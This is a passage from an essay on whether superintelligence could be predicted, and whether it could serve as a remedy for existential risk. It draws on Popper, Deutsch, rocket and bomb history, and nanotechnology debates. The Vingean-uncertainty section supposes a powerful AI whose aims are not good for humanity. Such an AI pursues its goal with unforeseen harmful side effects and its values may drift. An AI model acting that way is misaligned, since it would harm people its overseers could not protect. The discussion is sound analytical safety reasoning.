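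Assuming a sudden jump also makes the claim harder to refute. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the opposite view, on which AI progresses continuously and serious problems show up before any explosive stage. A decade in which little happens would count against that view, but not against the expectation of a jump from almost nothing, because a quiet period is what should come before such a jump.

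Giving a date puts a forecast back at some risk of refutation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology will arrive within 50 years, with every year equally likely, and a 90% chance that it never will. After 25 years without it, half of the 10% has gone, and the chance has fallen to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%, even if nobody expected a precursor. Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast of self-improving AI by about 2020 could be refuted in this way, and the date has passed. But this test fails if forecasters keep moving the date. O'Sullivan complains that human-level AI has been a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century, and Carrico makes much the same charge, that failures never count. Whether or not AI eventually arrives, a forecaster who moves the date without becoming less confident has ignored evidence.

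Defenders also cannot argue that superintelligence would come without precursors while citing Rybka and the AI systems of 2026 as signs that it is on its way. If they treat these systems as precursors, their claim belongs in the top row of the table, where the chances are better, but they then have to account for all the other evidence from these systems, including how they behave without exact instructions. Most defenders now point to existing systems, so they need the argument from discontinuity less than they did in 2010.

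The remedy claim faces a further problem, because it requires the machine to be benevolent as well as real. Engineers who build a technology gradually can test their methods on weaker versions. If superintelligence came in a jump, its makers would have had few weaker systems on which to test whether they could give a machine good aims, and the first full test would be on the superintelligence itself.

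## What can be known about an invention before it is made

If nobody can test a superintelligence before it exists, people can only know about it in advance by reasoning. Some philosophers think reasoning cannot provide advance knowledge of any truly new invention. Their arguments are good, but they rule out less than they first seem to.

### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The best-known argument comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. "Historicism" was his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to foresee the course of history by discovering its laws. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the argument's five steps, which are roughly these:

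1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for such predictions.
5. So historicism has an aim that it cannot achieve.

Popper's reason for the second step is that if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that understanding would have been part of what was known in 1957. He admitted this falls short of a logical proof. He said he had a formal proof, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results. He meant the proof to cover calculating machines as well as people, so it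 would also apply to a superintelligence.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food. Forecasts of background risk, the yearly existential risk without superintelligence, have the same weakness. Anyone who estimates the danger from engineered pandemics in 2080 has to assume something about vaccines that nobody has invented yet. McDonough adds that Marx made his own forecast less accurate by publishing it, since capitalists could read about the faults of capitalism and correct them. A widely believed warning about superintelligence might also prove wrong because it made people careful enough to avoid the disaster.

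David Gordon objects, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows any of it now. It does not follow that such knowledge exists, or that nobody can predict what people will later accept. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to.

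Gordon would still bet that unexpected discoveries will change history, so the second step is a reasonable conjecture from experience but not a truth of logic. He also points out that even if we can't foresee the whole course of history, we could foresee parts of it. Popper accepted something similar, as he didn't object to economists predicting that certain things will happen under certain conditions.

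### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre develops the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), in the chapter "The Character of Generalizations in Social Science", with an example he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, with some difficulty, what a rim, spokes and a hub would be, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the speaker has just invented it by explaining it.

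MacIntyre limits this claim to radically new concepts. Jules Verne and whoever made up the myth of Icarus could imagine flying machines without one, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. MacIntyre also distinguishes rational prediction from mere foretelling. He thinks Verne foretold the aeroplane only in the sense that Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, may have done in the sixteenth century.

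Superintelligence is not a radically new concept by this standard either. Anyone who knows what a machine is and has noticed that some minds are better than others can form the idea, as Good did in 1965. But a method of building superintelligence might be radically new, and in that case nobody could describe the method in advance or say when someone would think of it.

MacIntyre's second argument, from mathematics, is weaker. He imagines a computer program that picks out some of the still unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He says the program would need a decision procedure, a mechanical test that separates provable formulas from the rest. He also says the logician Alonzo Church gave the strongest reasons to believe that no such test exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's result only rules out a test that gives the right answer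 for every formula. A program can still find some provable formulas by listing valid proofs and reporting what they prove, which is all MacIntyre requires. Mathematicians can also have good reasons to expect a proof soon without being certain.

### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, follows Popper but focuses more on which forecasts remain legitimate. He calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has created yet. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Joe Walker, he gives the example of an energy forecast made in 1900. It would have left out nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could produce energy. Even a forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming would have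 gone wrong by concluding that it would largely replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and so prevent global warming, because nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn people against it.

Astronomers' forecasts of the orbit of Mars count as predictions, but even these assume that nobody will learn how to move Mars and decide to do it. Deutsch is confident in them because he can explain how extreme a change in human life moving Mars would take. He also admires an argument in Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. When Verne wrote it, explorers had seen stretches of coast in the far south, but nobody knew whether these belonged to a single continent that reached the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers and glaciers form on land, so the large number of icebergs in the far south must mean that there is a continent there.

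Walker reminds Deutsch of a passage in one of his books about people becoming immortal within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch answers that if he said it would happen within some number of years, that was a prophecy and he should not have written it. He defends a narrower claim, that nothing in existing biology requires a fixed limit on the human lifespan, and that ageing kills people through physical faults they could repair if they knew how. Writers on superintelligence also often confuse claims about what is possible with predictions of when it will happen. The claim that no known law of physics forbids superintelligence needs much less evidence than the claim that it will arrive by 2020.

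### Functions, limits and examples from nature

These arguments are compatible with knowing what an invention would do without knowing how it would work. Someone in the Stone Age who had to drag heavy loads could reasonably expect people to find an easier way of moving them. Gordon mentions that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. They could say what the device was for, and would have recognised one if they had seen it.

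Physical limits can also be known in advance, because they apply to every mechanism, including ones nobody has thought of. A signal from London to New York will always take at least 18 milliseconds, because light needs that long. No future power station will produce more energy than its fuel contains. A superintelligence would be subject to the same limits, so a promise that it could do anything is false.

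Nature can also show that something is possible. Birds showed that objects heavier than air can fly, long before anyone understood lift. The Sun provided similar evidence for nuclear energy, which weakens Deutsch's example a little. By the end of the nineteenth century, many geologists thought the Earth had existed for much longer than any known source of heat could have kept the Sun shining. In 1899 one of them, the American Thomas Chamberlin, suggested that atoms might contain enormous energies. Chamberlin could not have described a reactor, but he had good reason to expect that matter held an unknown source of energy.

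An existence proof from nature covers only what nature has done. Birds did not show that a machine could carry 300 passengers or fly faster than sound. Another example comes up in debates about how fast AI could change the physical world. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which proves that physical things can double extremely fast, but Epoch AI considers this weak evidence about AI. Flies make more flies out of rotting fruit, whereas a factory needs steel, chips and spare parts from hundreds of other factories.

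### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this kind of reasoning into a method while studying machines made of molecules. He named the new field "exploratory engineering", according to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler says that it explores "the timeless implications of known physical law" and leaves aside the time-bound consequences of human actions. His model is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who worked out at the start of the twentieth century that rockets could leave the Earth.

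Tsiolkovsky started from the conservation of momentum, which gives the rocket equation:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In modern figures, a rocket needs about 9.5 km/s to reach a low orbit, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance. Good hydrogen engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, but a cautious designer might count on only 3.5 km/s. The starting mass must then be e^(9.5/3.5), or about 15, times the final mass, so fuel and oxygen make up 93.4% of the rocket. If the engines and tanks take another 6%, about 0.6% remains for cargo, but if they take 7%, the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo.

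A two-stage rocket is much less sensitive to the weight of its engines and tanks than a single-stage rocket. Each stage provides half the speed, so fuel and oxygen make up only 74% of the mass at each ignition. Engines and tanks take another 6%, leaving about 20%. At the first ignition, that 20% is the whole second stage, and 20% of the second stage is cargo, so about 4% of the original mass reaches orbit as cargo. If the engines and tanks take 7% instead, the cargo falls only to about 3.5%.

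The second design shows what safety margins do in exploratory engineering. Someone who plans to build a rocket this year wants the best one a factory can make, but an exploratory engineer, whose design won't be built and tested for mistakes, wants one that would still work if several estimates were wrong, even if it is clumsy. Such a design sets a lower bound on what rockets can do, and people may later find much better ones.

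Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) applies the method to molecular machines. The first part covers physical principles, including errors, energy loss and uncertainty about where a part is. The second works up from single components to computers and manufacturing systems, and only the third covers how people could develop them. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the first chapter of a popular book on the same subject, follows a similar order, starting with what is physically possible and ending with political challenges.

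Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, accepts that nobody can foresee the content of new scientific knowledge, but thinks that foreseeing future technology is difficult rather than impossible, because engineers aim to do things, not to discover facts. This is a fair answer to Popper as long as the technology needs no new science. Newton's mechanics was enough for Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets, but an exploratory engineer in 1800 could not have designed a television, because the necessary physics was not yet known.

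In *Theoretical Applied Science*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo says that projections of more than fifty years that ignore such work are "at best complete nonsense". He admits that many people think poorly of the method. They have reason to be suspicious, because nobody builds the design, so a missing step can go unnoticed for decades without causing a failure that would reveal it. One commenter on the blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, for instance, complains that *Nanosystems* gives too little detail about how its diamond-like machines would work.

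Even a flawless design does not show when an invention will be built, how much it will cost or how it will be developed. Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. He could not have worked out from the equation that this would take 54 years, or that governments would pay for much of the work because they wanted missiles.

### What physics permits and what people can build

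Something is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, and technically possible if people have the knowledge, tools and materials to do it. Much of what is physically possible is far from technically possible. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must be possible because of what he calls the universality of computation. By this principle, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object to any level of detail, given the right program and enough time and memory. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do whatever a brain does.

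"Enough time and memory" could be an impractical amount. A human brain contains about 10^26 atoms. Storing a single byte for each would take hundreds of times as much data as humanity now produces in a year, and the computer would then have to work out how all the atoms move. Nobody thinks engineers need to copy a brain atom by atom, and a program that needs far less time and memory very probably exists. But the universality of computation only shows that some program exists and doesn't help engineers find it.

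Deutsch accepts that AGI is possible but rejects the predicted dates. He wrote in his essay that the field had made no progress towards AGI in six decades, and that a single idea might be missing, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". The notes to a later talk, which Siskin published in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, list AGI as inevitable but very hard, with no sign that it was imminent. The claim that there has been no progress is hard to maintain in 2026, when a single AI system can do many kinds of intellectual work. Deutsch can maintain it only because he holds that progress in AI is not progress towards AGI. Whether or not he is right about that, his argument from physics does not depend on when AGI arrives.

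Kaj Sotala begins *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* by separating the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how much time and how many resources that would take. The existence of brains is evidence on the first question but very little evidence on the second. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce brains, but the process was not directed at that goal, so its timetable is a poor guide to how long engineers would need.

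### How much of the remedy claim this settles

This kind of reasoning supports the feasibility of superintelligence more than any other part of the case. Brains show that matter can think at the human level, and there are physical reasons to expect that machines could go further. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while electronic circuits carry them at a large fraction of the speed of light, more than a million times as fast. A program that thought like a good scientist but 100 times as fast would do a century's thinking in a year. Deutsch points out that people could also easily copy an AGI program onto many computers, whereas every human scientist has to develop from birth.

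Neither speed nor copying guarantees a superintelligence. A thousand copies of a good scientist might work together no more closely than a university department does, and Bostrom excluded the scientific community from the definition because it is too loosely connected. Speed also doesn't help with problems that a thinker could not solve in any amount of time. Still, a human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit through a birth canal, and neither limit applies to a machine. It would be surprising if the best possible intellect fell within both limits. The physical possibility of superintelligence is therefore about as well supported as that of any unbuilt invention can be.

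Physics provides almost no support for the timing premise, because the premise depends on dates. The premise also requires a forecast of the other dangers, and Deutsch rejects most such forecasts. Walker asks him about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Deutsch answers that people should not use such figures unless a good explanation provides the probability. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth, but he thinks they have no way of estimating it for objects from outside the solar system.

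The effectiveness premise can be partly judged in advance. A forecaster can say what a universal vaccine would do and check that no physical law forbids one. Physical limits also show where extra intelligence would stop helping. Suppose a vaccine takes ten years to develop, five spent thinking and five spent waiting for cells to grow and trial volunteers to respond. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast would cut the thinking to about 18 days, but the project would still take a little over five years. A superintelligence might well design shorter trials, but a side effect that takes ten years to appear would not show up in a week-long trial.

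Deutsch has a more general reason for optimism. He thinks that fundamental knowledge protects people even from dangers they have not yet discovered, and that a little more knowledge, of hygiene or irrigation for example, would have saved every civilisation that has perished. If so, a machine that produced knowledge much faster than people should help against many threats, including some nobody has identified. But this argument assumes that people would receive the knowledge and that nobody would use it to attack them, so the benefit depends on the goals of the machine and its owners.

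### Predicting a mind that is smarter than its makers

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that extrapolation breaks down when writers try to imagine minds greater than their own. *Vingean uncertainty*, a LessWrong article that quotes the story of the rejection, argues that this is only partly right. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not predict its every move, but they did know that it would try to win.

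People can predict a result without foreseeing the steps that lead to it. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the more powerful a chess program is, the surer we become that it will win and the less sure we become of its next move. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and an observer, with no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. If a machine that picks moves at random took Deep Blue's place, the observer would still give each move a 5% chance but would make a completely different forecast of the game's result. If Deep Blue makes a strange move, the observer has probably missed something, but a strange move by the random machine is probably a blunder.

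In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes what an observer needs to know to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A friend is driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. He can't predict the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started, but he does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. If the friend secretly wanted to kidnap him, the friend's driving skill and knowledge of the streets would make the kidnapping more likely to succeed.

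A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the goal. Let *g* be the chance that a machine's aims are good for humanity, *c* the chance that the outcome is good if they are, and *e* the chance that it is good anyway if they are not. Then

P(good outcome) = *g* × *c* + (1 − *g*) × *e*

A weak machine has little influence on the future, so *c* and *e* are nearly equal. If both are 0.5, the chance of a good outcome is 50% whatever the machine's goals are. For a very powerful machine, *c* might be 0.99 and *e* 0.05. The chance of a good outcome is then 61% if *g* is 0.6, and 24% if *g* is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any machine powerful enough to achieve its goals. The more certain a defender is of the machine's abilities, the more the forecast depends on *g*.

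Deep Blue's goal was easy to specify because the rules of chess define winning exactly, and its programmers wrote the program that pursued it. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what is good for humanity. The makers of today's AI systems also train them instead of writing out their goals, and so far the evidence about what goals such systems have is mixed. Deep Blue's programmers could not have learned its goal from its ability. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people who find an alien machine with superconducting cables and well-made pipes. They could tell that its builders were extremely intelligent, but not what the machine was for.

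Knowing a superintelligence's main goal would not be enough to trust it. Deep Blue could only move pieces on a board, so its programmers had no reason to worry about side effects, but a driver who cares only about reaching the airport may run over pedestrians on the way. According to *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, a central difficulty with a possibly misaligned superintelligence is that people could predict that it would succeed at its goals, but not what it would do to achieve them. To trust it, they would have to know that its aims covered everything they would mind losing, including things they had forgotten to mention.

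A superintelligence would also have to stay benevolent. People usually argue that it would, because an agent with good aims would not choose to change them. Deutsch's essay gives a reason to doubt this. He thinks an AGI would be a person, able to create new ideas about morality as well as physics, and that a mind unable to break its makers' rules would lack the creativity that intelligence requires. If he is right, nobody could predict what an AGI would value after a century of thinking, and by Popper's argument neither could the AGI. Deutsch is less worried than this might suggest, because he sees the problem as the old one of how good ideas can defeat evil ones. But his view offers no guarantee in advance that an AGI would stay benevolent. Defenders of the remedy claim can reply that a machine might be brilliant at science and have fixed aims, as Deep Blue had in chess, and nothing known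 in physics rules that out.

The methods that support claims of feasibility give little help in judging whether a superintelligence would be benevolent. Tsiolkovsky could calculate what a rocket would do because he knew the law that governs rockets, but nobody knows a law that connects how people build a mind with what it will want. He could also add a second stage in case his estimates were wrong. Nobody can say what a safety margin in benevolence would be, because a machine that values almost everything people value might still sacrifice the one thing it leaves out. Parents are far more capable than their infants and usually take good care of them, which shows that a stronger mind can care for a weaker one. This is only a partial example, though, because natural selection gave parents that care over millions of years, and people have often treated weaker strangers much worse.

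## How nuclear weapons, flight and nanotechnology looked beforehand

Nobody had an atomic bomb until 1945, but physicists left dated records of what they knew, so we can check how speculative the bomb was in 1914, 1933 or 1940. The records for the aeroplane are nearly as good. Molecular nanotechnology is a useful comparison because people also made a detailed case for it, and decades later it still does not exist.

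### From Wells's novel to the MAUD report

H. G. Wells put "atomic bombs" into his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. Airmen drop them by hand, and they go on exploding for days. Wells had learned from the chemist Frederick Soddy that radium gives off far more energy than any fuel of the same weight. Radium releases that energy over thousands of years, though, and nobody knew how to speed it up, so Wells made up a way. A careful reader in 1914 could conclude that atoms hold a great deal of energy and that a bomb would need some way of releasing it quickly.

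By 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton at Cambridge could split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (MeV), more than thirty times the energy of the proton that caused it. But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus, so the experimenters put in roughly 50 million MeV for every 17 MeV they got back. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, told a meeting in September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from such transformations was "talking moonshine", according to a Times report reprinted by Today in Science History. A writer at the physics blog Backreaction (2011) considers the remark perfectly reasonable in context, and compares getting power this way to running an engine on antimatter from a particle accelerator.

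Rutherford was right about proton beams, but he could not rule out reactions that nobody had found. According to The New York Review of Books, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard objected at the time that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Szilard soon thought of a possible reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom of some element and the atom releases two neutrons. Those two would split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached most of the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. It would need no beam because it would make its own neutrons.

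Szilard did not know of any such element. On his blog Nuclear Secrecy, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines Szilard's 1934 patent application and finds a good idea along with many mistakes. In one version, carbon and beryllium would pass neutrons back and forth in a chain that never branched and that needed neutrons bound together in pairs, which nobody had observed. In another, beryllium would emit two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but each reaction uses up about 1.7 MeV, so the chain would die out. Szilard went on to design a reactor's heat exchanger and turbine without knowing what its fuel would be. An early draft mentioned uranium and thorium, but he removed that claim.

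Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard's patent before 1938. A reader who had studied Szilard replied that he was no crank for using paired neutrons, since Rutherford had suggested them in 1920. Both may be right. A careful assessor in 1934 could have said that a chain reaction would be enormously important if the right element existed, and that nobody had any sign of one. It would still have been worth paying someone to test the elements, because the idea was definite enough for an experimenter to know what to look for.

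In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Over Christmas, Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. Within months, several laboratories had shown that each split also releases neutrons, which could split more nuclei in a chain reaction. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts that Isidor Rabi asked the physicist Enrico Fermi about chain reactions and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant there was a remote possibility, about 10%. Rabi did not think 10% was remote.

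The 10% estimate may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten and the measurements of 1939 did not settle the question. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history by the physicist Henry Smyth, quotes a summary of the experiments up to the spring of 1940. Those experiments had not definitely proved that a chain reaction was possible, and were "still further" from disproving it.

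A chain reaction would not necessarily make a bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, and the usual plan was to slow the neutrons so that more would split the rare uranium-235. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) explained why no powerful bomb could work this way. With slow neutrons, the reaction takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow by a factor of 2.7. In about that time, the hot uranium bursts its container and spreads out too far to keep reacting, so the explosion is about as strong as one from ordinary explosives. Nearly pure uranium-235 would work with fast neutrons, which would cut the time for the same growth to four billionths of a second. The reaction could then use up a kilogram in about a quarter of a millionth of a second.

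They also worked out how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit a nucleus. At the critical size, fission produces neutrons exactly as fast as the surface loses them. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons, so Frisch and Peierls argued from theory that nearly every collision would cause fission, and assumed that each nucleus presents a target of 10^-23 square centimetres. With a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the rest is arithmetic:

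- nuclei per cubic centimetre = 15 × 6.0 × 10^23 / 235 = 3.8 × 10^22
- average distance a neutron travels before a collision = 1 / (3.8 × 10^22 × 10^-23) = 2.6 cm
- critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 = 2.1 cm
- critical mass = (4/3) × π × 2.1³ × 15 = about 600 grams

In *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025), the physicist Cameron Reed gives the modern figure as about 46 kilograms and attributes the error to the assumed target size. A 46-kilogram sphere is about 17 centimetres across, four times as wide as theirs, and because mass grows with the cube of the width, it is more than seventy times as heavy. Reed had nevertheless called the analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). That judgement is reasonable, because the bomb was still possible and an aeroplane can carry 46 kilograms as well as 600 grams. The mistake did make a great difference to the cost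 and the timetable. The plant imagined in the memorandum, which made 100 grams a day, would take 460 days to make a critical mass instead of six.

The British government set up a group of physicists, the MAUD Committee, to check whether an atomic bomb was feasible. The MAUD Committee (1941) wrote that it had begun with "more skepticism than belief", but it concluded that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. It estimated that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and that a separation plant would cost about £5 million, or $20 million. In fact, the bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945, and the American gaseous diffusion plant alone cost around $500 million. The committee was right about feasibility but much too optimistic about cost and timing, as we would expect of a judgment that rests mainly on physics.

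The committee also admitted that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale". Less than a critical mass of uranium-235 cannot explode, and a critical mass would take years to make. But its members could test most of the parts. They could measure neutrons with tiny samples and separate isotopes in a laboratory, and they planned a 20-stage model of the plant before anyone spent large sums. They thought their estimate of the critical size was very unlikely to be wrong enough to change the conclusion. The estimate was about four times too low, but the conclusion held. According to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US Energy Department history, the committee's work helped the American bomb effort to "turn the corner".

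If "merely imaginary" means that only a story supports an idea, the atomic bomb stopped being merely imaginary in March 1940, more than five years before the first test. The discovery of fission had made a chain reaction a serious possibility by 1939, but the known arguments seemed to rule out a bomb. Frisch and Peierls described a mechanism to which those arguments did not apply, gave figures for it, and said which figure they had guessed. Nobody could have worked this out by reasoning alone in 1934, because fission had not yet been discovered.

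### What Newcomb could have known in 1903

On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb published "The Outlook for the Flying Machine" in the weekly magazine *The Independent*. Newcomb, one of the most respected scientists in America, thought the outlook was poor. According to *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary from the time, the argument he considered most fundamental was that a machine's weight grows with the cube of its length, while its wing area grows only with the square. Doubling every dimension of a model that flies makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the load.

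The law is correct and still constrains designers, but it does not rule out large aircraft, because lift also depends on speed. Lift is proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can carry its weight if it flies about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). It then needs about 1.4 times as much engine power for each kilogram. Newcomb had found a real disadvantage of size, and whether inventors could overcome it depended on how much power an engine could produce for its weight. That ratio was rising fast. In his introduction to *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), the engineer Octave Chanute recalled that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. The Wrights' petrol engine of 1903 weighed about 15 pounds per horsepower.

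Newcomb's other objection was that an aeroplane could not land. Only speed holds it up, he argued, so when the pilot slows down, "he falls a dead mass". Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the passage, in which he doubts that any inventor has even put a solution on paper. By then Wilbur Wright had done so. In June 1903 he told the Western Society of Engineers about the hundreds of glides the brothers had made in 1902, each of which ended in a landing without an engine. The society printed the talk in August, as The Henry Ford's *Pamphlet, "Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight," Wilbur Wright, 1903* records. Newcomb had also imagined a machine travelling at several hundred feet per second, while the Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 45 feet per second.

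The glides also answered the question about power. In a glide, gravity does the work of an engine, so the slope of the descent shows how much push the machine needs. The 1902 glider came down about one metre for every eight it travelled, which means that air resistance was about an eighth of its weight. Suppose that a powered machine of similar shape weighs 340 kilograms with its pilot and flies at 14 metres a second. Then

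air resistance = 340 × 9.8 / 8 = about 420 newtons

power = 420 × 14 = about 5.9 kilowatts

If the propellers waste 30% of the engine's power, the engine has to supply about 8.4 kilowatts, or 11 horsepower. The Wrights' engine gave about 12 horsepower. The brothers had better data than this rough calculation uses, from wind-tunnel tests in 1901 as well as from their glides. Wilbur Wright (1903) reported in a July letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, that the 1902 glider's calculated performance closely matched what they had observed.

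In the autumn of 1903, a careful assessor who had read the engineering journals could have expected powered flight fairly soon, but someone who read only the newspapers would have had good reason not to. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had just tried to launch a large, well-funded machine over the Potomac, and Scientific American (1903) described its wings, propellers and rudder as "masses of threads, rags, and splinters". According to Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong*, the New York Times concluded that flight might take between one million and ten million years. On 17 December the Wrights made four powered flights, the longest lasting about a minute.

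Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. In the same article he thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces that could carry people between continents faster than any bird. His mistake was to think that long-distance flight needed new forces. He held that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could make it practical. After Harry Atwood flew between St. Louis and New York in a machine made of known substances, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) reminded readers of Newcomb's claim.

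### Molecular nanotechnology, still unbuilt

Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing in a scientific paper in 1981 and in the book *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Tiny machines called assemblers would hold reactive molecules in place and build things from them with atomic precision, and some could build more assemblers. *Nanosystems* (1992) added calculations for bearings, gears and computers, based on known physics. This made the proposal much more thorough than Szilard's in 1934, which described a reactor without establishing which element could sustain the chain reaction.

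The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control about a dozen atoms around the site at once, and there is no room for that many fingers. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atoms they held might stick to them. Smalley called these the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers. Drexler replied in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole molecules together in the right position, much as enzymes do, and the ribosomes in every living cell already build proteins to order. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said that his machines would work without a liquid. Smalley thought that such machines would need fingers after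 all, and the exchange ended there.

Neither man could point to an experiment that settled the question. Smalley had good reason to say that chemistry is harder than pushing blocks together, but he never showed that every possible arrangement would fail. The ribosome proves that molecular machines can build things from instructions, but not that machines can do the same with diamond in a vacuum, which has no known precedent in nature.

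The British physicist Richard Jones made more detailed criticisms. He accepted that no law of physics forbids Drexler's machines and asked whether they would work in practice. Very small pieces of diamond might rearrange their own surfaces. Friction might be severe, because small machines have so much surface for their size. A factory that must keep out every stray molecule also has to let its raw materials in. And heat shakes everything at this scale. The typical distance that heat moves a part is

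√(kT / stiffness)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the temperature. At room temperature, *kT* is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres, which is small beside the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. If the stiffness is only 0.1 newtons per metre, as it might be for a soft biological molecule, the wobble is 0.2 nanometres and the part can miss its target altogether. Drexler chose diamond for this reason. Jones drew a different lesson, that engineers should copy living cells, which use soft parts and put the shaking to work.

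In Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, Jones reports that Nordmann wanted scientists to publicly distinguish what is physically possible from what is technically feasible. Nordmann complained that citizens could not prepare for "everything that does not contradict outright a few laws of nature", and supported a call for a scientific academy to study whether molecular manufacturing was possible. The US National Research Council did study the question. It concluded in 2006 that theorists could calculate how such systems might perform, but that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates or efficiencies they would reach, and it recommended funding experiments.

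Since then, chemists have built molecular motors and won a Nobel Prize for them, folded DNA into complicated shapes, and used microscope tips to move single atoms. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, forty years after *Engines of Creation*. Defenders of the idea say that governments spent their nanotechnology budgets on new materials instead. Critics think the problems were as hard as they looked. The lack of an assembler fits either account, so it is weak evidence about whether one is possible, though it is strong evidence against the early dates some people predicted, including Yudkowsky in 1999.

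Yudkowsky's failed forecast is also relevant to the claim that superintelligence would be a remedy for existential risk. If people had rushed to build superintelligence around 2000 as a defence against nanotechnology, they would have taken on the transition risk to escape a danger that still has not appeared a quarter of a century later.

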